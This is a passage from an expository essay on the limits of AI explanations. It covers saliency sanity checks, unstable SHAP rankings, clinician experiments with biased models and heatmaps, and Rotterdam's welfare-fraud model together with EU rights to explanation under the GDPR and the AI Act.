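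### Saliency maps and the randomization tests

Before these theorems, researchers had found that some attributions barely depended on the model. They studied saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. If the map looks the same afterwards, it cannot be describing what the network learned, so it cannot help find the network's faults. Another check compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on images with shuffled labels.

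*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the attribution methods tested fully passed checks of whether their maps depend on what the network has learned. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the network had been trained on correct labels or random ones. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, was among those that failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes it as independent of both the model's weights and its training data.

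Later work made these results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on specially built images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, with maps that highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from the maps of a random network. A method's failure on one set of images may therefore come partly from the images, since a good map and a bad one can look alike when there is only one object to highlight.

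The result of a randomization test can also depend on how researchers compare the two maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, for one type of map, the versions from before and after randomization had a similarity of 0.963 on a common measure where 1 means a perfect match. But the most strongly highlighted tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites earlier research showing that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because the maps retain some of the image's own structure. For such reasons, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test only as a supplement to other evidence.

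Researchers still use the test, and it still finds problems. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of models that detect crop diseases, randomizing just the final layer substantially changed the Grad-CAM maps, which then had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after two parts of the network were randomized, and they changed much more only when the randomization reached earlier layers. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. In *READ* (2026), which tested attributions for video models, randomizing the weights substantially changed every method's maps.

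However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, and integrated gradients shows why. Its maps depended on the weights more than those of any other method in one of *READ*'s comparisons, yet it is complete and linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to it. A map can change whenever the model changes without showing how changing the input would affect the output.

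### Correlated inputs and retrained models

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as the perimeter and area of cells in a tumour sample, a model can rely on either one and predict equally well. Retraining it with a different random seed may then reverse their order in a SHAP ranking.

In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that this is unavoidable. They prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once match each model's own attributions, stay the same for all models, and put every pair of inputs in order. If one model ranks perimeter above area and another ranks area above perimeter, a single ranking cannot match both. The proof takes only four lines because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that such models exist. The researchers had a computer check their proofs,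 which confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

Caraker and colleagues tested how often the order changes in practice by training 20 boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, or 68%, more than a tenth of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair of correlated inputs. This happened in 93% of the datasets with 20 or more inputs. In a simulation of loan decisions with several correlated income inputs, the main reason for refusal would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants.

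Some of the preprint's stronger claims are poorly supported by its own data. Testing each model on different patients exaggerated the instability in the breast cancer experiment. When Caraker and colleagues used the same patients for every model, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. Their formula for boosted trees predicts that when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, a model will use the dominant one about 5.3 times as often as the other, but they observed ratios between 1.3 and 2.5 and had to add a fitted correction. They also say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, which is wrong because SHAP has both.

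Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models, which they say cuts the rate of reversals below 1%. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, averages over 25 models still reversed 29.8% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50 in total, so every average of 50 distinct models would have been identical. An average also doesn't describe any particular model, including the one a hospital or bank uses.

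Correlation between inputs does not by itself make their ranking unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, although some inputs were strongly correlated, because one input in each pair mattered much more than the other. The preprint is good evidence that a ranking from one model can be an accident of training when correlated inputs are about equally important. Such a ranking may still be right about its own model, since the two models may really use different inputs, but it is a poor guide to which input matters for the disease or the debt.

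### Attributions as a debugging aid

Attributions still have a good defence, starting with the models they describe exactly. If a model adds up its inputs with fixed weights, SHAP gives each input its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, and LIME can recover the weights too. Such models are widely used, and version 1 of the sepsis alarm was one. SHAP values for its weighted sum would have revealed the weights to anyone who knew the patients' data. Attributions are therefore of some use to outsiders who cannot see a simple model's weights, although critics can reply that people need explanations most for complex models.

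For complex models, the defence of attributions depends on what developers do with them. When LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup demonstration, a developer could have deleted the word from some messages and run the classifier again, or counted how often it appeared in each class of the training data. Either check would have shown whether the attribution was right, even if LIME was unreliable. If it was wrong, the developer would have lost only a few minutes.

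The theorems are less of a problem for debugging than for certification. When an attribution looks suspicious, a developer can test the model for the suspected fault, and the test supplies the proof. An attribution that doesn't look suspicious suggests nothing to test, and by the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues it cannot show that the model ignores an input. A method that sometimes misses faults can therefore be used to look for them, but not to certify that there are none.

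Attributions also save work when a model is too large to test exhaustively. An engineer could change each of the hospital-return model's 3,956 inputs separately, but a fault may depend on a pair of inputs, and there are about 7.8 million pairs. It is sensible to test the inputs with the largest attributions first, as long as nobody treats the untested ones as safe.

The evidence for this use is encouraging but limited. The newsgroup classifier was a demonstration on public data, not a deployed system, and the two-object images were built so that researchers knew the right answer. Günther and colleagues report that attributions have been difficult to apply to complex systems, even for developers debugging their own models. A fair test would give two teams the same faulty models and the same amount of time, provide attributions to only one team, and compare how many faults each team found.

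### What a regulator or engineer may infer

For the bleeding patient in the first section, SHAP gave more points to heart rate than to age. An engineer can infer that the model's output depends on heart rate for at least some inputs. The most widely used version of SHAP supports this inference because it fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, so when computed exactly it gives 0 to any input the model ignores. Some other versions can give a large value to an ignored input. Even with the most widely used version, the output may depend on heart rate only in combinations that never occur, since that version can feed the model a newborn's heart rate together with an 80-year-old's age.

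The engineer cannot infer that a lower heart rate would lower the score. To find out, she has to enter a lower rate and run the model again. This shows how the score changes, but no test of the model can show whether treatment to slow the patient's heart would prevent a bleed.

If heart rate had a value of 0, she could not conclude that the model ignores it, as the three models in the first table illustrate. The larger value for heart rate also does not show that it matters more than age in medicine, because a retrained model might reverse the order of the two values if heart rate and age were closely related.

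A regulator that receives only a file of attributions is in a weaker position than the engineer, because it cannot run the model to check them and a provider can build a model whose explanations look harmless. Access to the model would be more useful to a regulator than any number of attributions. If a provider refuses access, the regulator could at least require the facts that make explanations informative, such as a limit on how fast the output can change or a region in which the explanation holds, with evidence for them.

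Either of them would do better to start with a specific claim than with an attribution. For the X-ray model, the claim might be that no change to the watermark, within a stated range, moves the predicted risk by more than one percentage point. A tester can try to refute this by running the model, and a known limit on how sharply its output can change would determine how many runs are enough. A claim in this form can go into a safety case, but it would cover only the watermark, and every other input would still need testing.

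## Clinicians shown a biased model together with its explanation

Doctors usually have only a model's output and perhaps a coloured map laid over the X-ray, whereas an engineer who doubts an attribution can change the input and run the model again. Regulators have hoped that such explanations would help doctors catch faulty models. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university published a randomized study in JAMA that tested whether explanations help in this way.

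### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was the cause, and the researchers measured the share of correct judgements.

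The clinicians assessed two patients without help to set a baseline. For six others, they also saw a model's rating of how likely each of the three conditions was. Some ratings came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a saliency heatmap with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone.

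AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | |
| Normal model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

If clinicians made three judgements for each of 100 patients, they would get about 219 of the 300 right on their own and about 185 with the biased model. Adding heatmaps to the biased model would raise the total to about 192. Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement of 2.3 percentage points was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

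The attributions in this study showed the model's fault, though attributions can also misdescribe a model. The University of Michigan published one of the X-rays, in which the colour lies over the bones instead of the lungs. The model was actually estimating the patient's age, and low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both an explanation and what it communicates. Here the clinician had to notice that the model was using the bones, work out that it was inferring the patient's age from them, and conclude that it was giving age far too much weight. The last step is hard to make from a single case, because older people do get pneumonia more often. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against or towards particular groups of patients, so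 many had no reason to look for such a bias.

A hospital could miss the problem even if it measured its clinicians' overall accuracy. Suppose a model behaves like the study's normal model for 90% of patients and like its biased model for the other 10%. Based on the study's figures, clinicians with heatmaps would be about 3 percentage points more accurate overall than without the model, even though they would be 9 points less accurate for the 10%.

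### Whether a heatmap exposes a wrong answer

Jabbour and colleagues built their biased models to be badly wrong, whereas a Canadian experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, used an ordinary model with ordinary errors. The experiment asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to judge from brain scans whether each of 25 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, had a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The doctors gave their own answer first, then saw the model's answer, and finally saw a heatmap, and they could change their answer each time. To produce the heatmaps, the researchers compared 16 attribution methods and chose the one that best reflected the model's computation.

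The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and the final figure was about the same as the model's own 88%.

These averages do not reveal whether the heatmaps helped doctors recognise the model's mistakes. The paper's counts of 759 decisions do, once they are split by whether the model was right:

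| Wrong answers by doctors | Model right (670 decisions) | Model wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's answer | 94 | 39 |
| After seeing the model's answer | 58 | 47 |
| After also seeing the heatmap | 54 | 46 |

Doctors corrected many of their errors after seeing the model's answer, but also made a few new ones. After seeing the heatmap, they dropped the model's wrong answer three times and adopted it twice. If the heatmaps had helped doctors spot a wrong answer, the figure of 47 should have fallen sharply. The 89 decisions concern only three scans, so other scans might have given a different result.

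Interviews with five of the doctors help to explain why. The heatmap showed them which areas had affected the model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered or why. One doctor wondered whether a coloured area marked dead tissue inside the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue had no colour. "It's just confusing," the doctor said. The doctors had also answered twice before they saw the heatmaps, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

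### Other experiments with explanations

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown et al., 2025), a preprint review of studies with at least 30 participants, found 13 that measured how explanations changed the performance of clinicians working with AI. Performance improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two. The six include Jabbour et al. and Jin et al.

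Such a count gives small studies, which can miss real effects, the same weight as large ones. It also combines very different tasks, from sore throats examined by video to skin cancer. The reviewers found a more useful pattern in how clinicians responded to wrong advice. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept it, while in two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained a wrong answer. Explanations can therefore increase or reduce over-reliance, which is following a system when it is wrong.

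Many medical decisions have no known correct answer, including how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive-care doctors a series of sepsis cases and compared their prescriptions with those of doctors who had no advice. An AI recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and one that came with a list of the most important inputs changed it by 85. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice than those who did not. A hospital may therefore learn little about how an explanation affects its staff's decisions by asking whether they find it useful.

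A much smaller Oxford study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result on that last point. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. When the model also showed them similar parts of images from its training data, the error fell to 14.3 days, though this further drop could be due to chance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. Some participants did worse with the explanations than without, and those who called them helpful were mostly the ones who improved. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images once explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. No information collected beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted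 who would benefit.

The form of the explanation may matter. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of medical images. In several, clinicians did better with explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts. Heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but had less clear effects on their decisions. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile, and the Oxford experiment, which used examples, found no significant gain in accuracy.

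There is less evidence about explanations written by a language model. Jackson and colleagues include a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic problems, some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot alone did better than the physicians, but access to it did not improve their performance. The trial compared access with no access, so it did not isolate the effect of the chatbot's explanations. A written explanation could address the neurosurgeons' complaint by naming the feature and giving a reason. It could also be more dangerous than a heatmap when the answer is wrong, because a heatmap that highlights an elderly patient's bones looks odd, while a fluent paragraph about fever and cloudy lungs would read like a colleague's opinion.

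### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One possible cause is that explanations make an AI's advice more persuasive. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, outside medicine, in which people moved further towards an AI's advice when it came with an explanation, and a poor explanation moved them as far as a good one. In the Oxford study, participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates when they saw explanations, although their accuracy did not significantly improve. Persuasive heatmaps cannot account for the result in JAMA, however, because the ratings alone made clinicians do worse, and adding heatmaps neither increased nor corrected that harm.

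The clinicians had good reason to follow the rating. Unaided, they got more than a quarter of their judgements wrong, and the normal model made them more accurate. But they needed a way to tell when a usually accurate tool was wrong, and in most of these experiments the explanation did not give them one.

Lack of time probably makes the problem worse. In an editorial published with the JAMA study and quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would add to errors from deferring to a machine. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosing lung cancer alone did worse under a time limit. Doctors under the same limit who had AI did as well as those with no limit, because they relied on it. This reliance would pass on the AI's errors if it were inaccurate. Time pressure is unlikely to be the main cause in the experiments themselves, where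 no patient was waiting. Nagendran's doctors spent a median of about 80 seconds on each case with or without an explanation, which suggests that few of them studied the explanations closely.

Clinicians also have no independent way to check the model. If they compare its diagnosis with the symptoms and laboratory results, they are relying on their own opinion, which they were already unsure about. They cannot see what the model would have answered for a younger patient with the same lungs, and they may learn the right diagnosis only days later, or never. In a study of 50 general practitioners that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

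In two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, specialists were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. But specialists also tended to trust AI less in general, so they may have avoided incorrect advice partly because they were more likely to ignore any AI advice, including good advice.

### The defence of imperfect explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that they can still be useful. A doctor's account of a diagnosis often fails to match the mental process that produced it, and colleagues rely on it anyway. Scientists likewise learn from simplified models they know to be false.

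Hatherley and colleagues claim that explanations can help in three ways. The first is functional understanding, the ability to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. The second is accuracy. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. The third is justification. A doctor who combines an explanation with facts about how the developers built and tested the system, what data they used and where it is known to fail can give better reasons for following or rejecting its advice.

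The experiments support the claim about accuracy, since explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies. In the JAMA study, clinicians also gained more from the normal model when it came with heatmaps, though only by 1.5 points. The evidence on wrong advice is harder to interpret. Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner's conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but Jackson and colleagues list the same study among the three in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. They also count it as one of the five successes, which is possible because an explanation can do more good on the many correct answers than harm on the few wrong ones, though the wrong ones matter most for a safety criterion.

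Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations also encourage overconfidence, and they see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. One reason to do so is that a doctor can question a colleague, but a neurosurgeon cannot get a heatmap to explain why half the dead tissue has no colour. Another is that a biased model repeats its error in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's bad habit affects that colleague's patients.

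They also propose ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making doctors wait 30 seconds or commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. Jin's doctors did commit first, and in the 50 decisions where they had been right and the model wrong, they kept their answer 42 times. This looks promising, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the model's answer straight away. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review instead found better joint performance when the AI's advice came before the clinician's own assessment. Hospitals would need to test such a rule on the task in question before relying on it.

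In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues against relying on validated performance alone, and holds that better outcomes are themselves a reason to want explainability for many current systems. People in the organisation using the system have to oversee it and answer for its decisions. When they cannot do this well, results often get worse, even if the AI is more accurate than what it replaced.

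The experiments support his premise that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the final result. Physicians with access to a chatbot that outperformed them did no better than those without it, and the sonographers remained less accurate than the model helping them. The experiments give less support to the idea that explaining the output will fix this, since clinicians in the JAMA study had an explanation and still could not oversee the biased model.

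Buijsman's advice avoids much of this difficulty. He recommends against uses in which the AI largely makes the decision and a person only checks its output, a task the JAMA study showed clinicians do badly. In other roles, he thinks even an opaque system can be acceptable for high-risk work, as long as people can explain the decision itself. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia can point to the fever, the blood results and the cloudy area on the X-ray, even if she does not understand the software that prompted her to look again. If her only reason is that the model gave a high rating, she cannot answer for the decision.

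Explanations may be more useful before a model reaches the ward. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends looking at which inputs matter most across many patients, since an unusually large influence of age, race or gender can reveal a systematic bias. Colour over the bones in one X-ray is hard to interpret, but the same pattern in hundreds of X-rays would be strong evidence that the model was using something other than the lungs. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that researchers built to predict deaths in hospital from a large set of patient records. When they examined it, they found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. This probably held in the old records, but the prediction would fail if visiting habits changed, and staff might then act too late or treat patients who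 did not need it. As with the asthma rule, anyone who finds such a pattern at this stage can act on it before any patient is harmed.

### What written cases leave out

Acute respiratory failure accounted for more than 1.4 million deaths in the United States between 2014 and 2018, according to *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*. But the JAMA study measured diagnoses in vignettes, and a wrong diagnosis does not always lead to death. On a ward, doctors can treat two possible causes at once, order another test, ask a colleague or change course when the patient fails to improve. Nagendran and colleagues list as a limitation that their own vignettes did not show how patients responded to treatment. An 11-point fall in accuracy could therefore overstate the harm to patients.

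The published results could also understate the harm from a biased model. Clinicians on a ward are interrupted and tired, and they cannot put a case aside. For some patients, by the time a wrong diagnosis is corrected, the right treatment no longer works. The results do not separate mistakes that a team would have caught the next morning from mistakes that nobody could have reversed. A hospital would need both numbers to judge how much safety a clinician's review provides.

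Six vignettes in one sitting also give a clinician little chance to learn that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people. A clinician who used the model every day might notice the bias, or might come to trust the model so much that she stopped looking for errors. The study cannot show which is more likely. Its models also had crude, deliberate biases. A real bias that affects fewer patients or shifts the ratings only slightly would be harder to spot.

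More realistic experiments are possible. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tested doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit, where they examined a mannequin and a nurse asked them to prescribe for the next hour. A randomized trial on real wards could compare outcomes for patients whose doctors do or do not see explanations from a model believed to be sound. But no ethics committee should let researchers give real patients' doctors a model the researchers know to be biased. Direct evidence on how clinicians handle a faulty model will therefore have to come from simulations, or from hospitals that discover the fault after using the model.

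## A Dutch city's welfare-fraud model and the European right to an explanation

The clinicians in those experiments knew that a model had rated their patients. Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and did not tell those recipients that a model had picked them. European law now gives people affected by such systems a right to an explanation. How much this right protects them depends on which harms come from a lack of reasons, and on whether the reasons arrive in time.

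### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

*Bijstand* is a Dutch benefit for people who can work but have no job and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. In Rotterdam 6.1% of residents receive it, the highest share in the country. Dutch law requires cities to re-examine recipients' eligibility periodically, though no more than once every two years. Officials traditionally chose recipients at random, on experts' judgement or after tips from other residents. If Rotterdam chose purely at random, a recipient could expect a re-examination about once every six years.

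The city developed a model with the consulting firm Accenture to target these checks. Like version 2 of the sepsis alarm, it added up the outputs of many small decision trees. It used 315 inputs, including personal characteristics, relationships, barriers to work and appointments with the municipality. Age was the most important, followed by the number of people sharing the recipient's living costs and the number of missed appointments. In 2019 the model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations, although it never officially left the pilot stage. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021.

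That year the Rotterdam Court of Audit reported that the welfare department had not clearly assigned responsibility for the system and had not been open enough with recipients. Two years later, journalists at Lighthouse Reports published the training data, the model and its code. Of the dozens of cities they had contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. They found that the model performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups much more often than expected. The training data probably contributed to this, because they came from cases that experts had chosen to investigate, in which some groups may have been overrepresented.

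This account comes from Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, used the published material to examine the whole system with methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures to control a process. They first defined the process as paying the right people the right amount at the right time. They then mapped everyone who influenced it, from the consultants who interviewed recipients to the teams that selected and investigated them, and looked for points where a necessary action might be missing, badly timed or unsafe. They identified five hazards and asked whether any explanation method could remove or reduce each one. They assumed that the explanations would be faithful and meaningful, which is generous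 given the proofs about feature attributions.

### Five hazards, two of which an explanation could reduce

**Poor data.** Some of the model's 50 most important inputs were of a kind that an expert commission considered inappropriate for profiling, for example because they were subjective. An explanation might lead officials to question such an input, but deciding whether it is a fair basis for an investigation takes legal and practical judgement. Bias that depends on several inputs at once is also hard to detect from explanations. The journalists' profile of a single mother combined about five inputs, and the model's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs alone. Rotterdam had built tools to measure whether the model treated groups differently, but the staff who ran the model never used them. Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot adequately deal with the hazard of poor data. That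 may be slightly harsh, since LIME did reveal a bad input in the newsgroup classifier, but the city would still have had to fix the data.

Staff were supposed to filter the model's selections, but they could not see why someone had a high score and could misread the results. Explanations could reduce this risk, although every method has a drawback. A simpler stand-in for the model cannot fully match it. Graphs of how inputs interact can cover only a few of the combinations. Showing staff typical and unusual cases might alert them to a vulnerable group but would not show how the model works. For recipients, researchers usually suggest counterfactuals, but when Buszydlik and colleagues tried a standard method on the Rotterdam model, some changed as many as 70 inputs.

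The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them, so they would not have known to ask for an explanation. It is unclear whether the investigators knew. Explanation software does not address this problem, which the city could have solved by adding a sentence to its letters.

People who need a benefit to buy food hesitate to complain about the office that pays it, and few of them could argue that a model had treated them unfairly, so the city may learn of a problem long after the harm begins. Explanations could help by telling people how to lower their scores, for example by keeping appointments, but people cannot change other factors, such as their age. Buszydlik and colleagues think many would need a person to help them understand the advice and use their rights.

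A finding of no fraud should make the city trust a recipient more, but the model's score stays the same if the recipient's circumstances do. If a city investigated one recipient in six each round, random selection would pick about one in 36 in both of two successive rounds, while a model with unchanging scores would pick the same sixth both times. Some people in Rotterdam did face several investigations while the model was in use. Explaining their scores would not have prevented this, but staff could have checked when the city had last investigated each person before approving another investigation.

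Explanations could therefore reduce two of the five hazards. Buszydlik and colleagues acknowledge that this count is a matter of judgement. Other analysts might draw the boundaries of the system differently, and the city declined an interview. The count also does not show how many people each hazard harmed.

A readable model would have had much the same limits. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that only readable models should make fully automated decisions, because post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to support an appeal. But Buszydlik and colleagues point out that most recipients would not understand even a logistic regression with 315 inputs. Replacing the model would not have fixed the missing notice or the repeated investigations either.

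### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put forward their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards. Since a welfare office usually acts under such a law, how a recipient can contest a decision may depend heavily on national legislation.

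Article 15 lets a person ask whether an organisation has made such a decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can request this at any time, but they can ask for the reasons for a particular decision only after the organisation has made it.

Rotterdam could have argued that these rules did not apply because its staff reviewed the model's selections. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) weakened this argument in a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The same reasoning might cover a city whose staff mostly follow a model's ranking, but a court would also have to accept that selection for re-examination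 is a significant effect.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. When she asked for the reasons, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it provided showed that she had very good credit, which contradicted the assessment. The agency claimed that trade secrets allowed it to withhold the rest.

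The court ruled that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation", so that they can contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

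The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation has to be faithful as well as easy to understand. A company that offered a plausible feature attribution without checking it against the model would be taking a legal risk. The court's suggestion about different data is a counterfactual explanation, which works well if a score depends on a few facts such as age and address. An explanation that changed 70 inputs, as some of the Rotterdam counterfactuals did, would hardly be concise.

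### What the AI Act adds, and from when

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision need not be fully automated, so a human review like Rotterdam's would not remove the right. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. A model that selects recipients for re-examination would probably count.

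White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems would have begun. For the uses in Annex III, which include access to essential services, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives older systems intended for public authorities until August 2030.

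Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list it among the 11 changes it describes. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so a court may have to decide whether people can use the right before December 2027, and whether the longer deadline for older public systems delays it further.

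| Provision | What it provides | When it helps | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Information about the logic of an automated decision | On request, usually after the decision | 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Limits on automated decisions, and ways to contest them | Limits before, contest after | 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | After the decision | August 2026 on a literal reading |
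| AI Act Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Risk management, human oversight and accuracy | Before and during use | December 2027; August 2030 for older public systems |

As the last row shows, the law requires more than explanations. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce foreseeable risks for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 requires accuracy that suits the system's purpose. The risk management required by Article 9 could have dealt with repeated investigations. Article 26, which requires organisations to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, would have dealt with the missing notice.

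The 2026 amendments also added Article 4a, which, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives organisations a broader legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Rotterdam's staff, however, already had tools for comparing groups and did not use them. Human oversight can also fail. The city's staff were supposed to filter the model's selections, but biased selections still led to investigations.

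### Which welfare harms a city can repair

A right that people use after a decision protects them only as far as the city can repair the damage. Suppose a city wrongly stops a benefit of €1,300 a month and restores it three months later with €3,900 in back pay. A recipient with savings might end up almost where she started, but one who missed three rent payments and lost her home would not. Compensation can repair most financial loss, though it does least for people who rely on a benefit for basic needs.

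Buszydlik and colleagues describe how, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm used by the tax authority led to unjustified fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families and drove many households into poverty, or deeper into it. Cancelling the debts and paying compensation cannot undo the years that children spent in households without enough money.

Other harms cannot be fixed by reversing a decision. Rotterdam's model selected people for investigation but did not itself stop their payments. If investigators found no fraud, the recipient kept her benefit, so the city had no wrong decision to overturn and no money to repay. But she had still lost time and privacy, and perhaps had spent weeks worrying about her income. If the city chose her partly because she was a single mother, an apology and a payment might acknowledge the discrimination but would not undo the investigation.

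Delay can also make a repairable harm permanent, because a person without rent money cannot wait years for an explanation. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not given enough information to a woman who had been refused a phone contract. The company provided nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to act. She had to sue again, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

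A city can repair more of its mistakes if it keeps paying benefits until an investigator has established that the recipient is ineligible. It would pay some ineligible people and might struggle to recover the money. But the loss would fall on the city's budget, which can absorb many small errors, instead of on a household that a single error may ruin.

### Explanations between opposed parties

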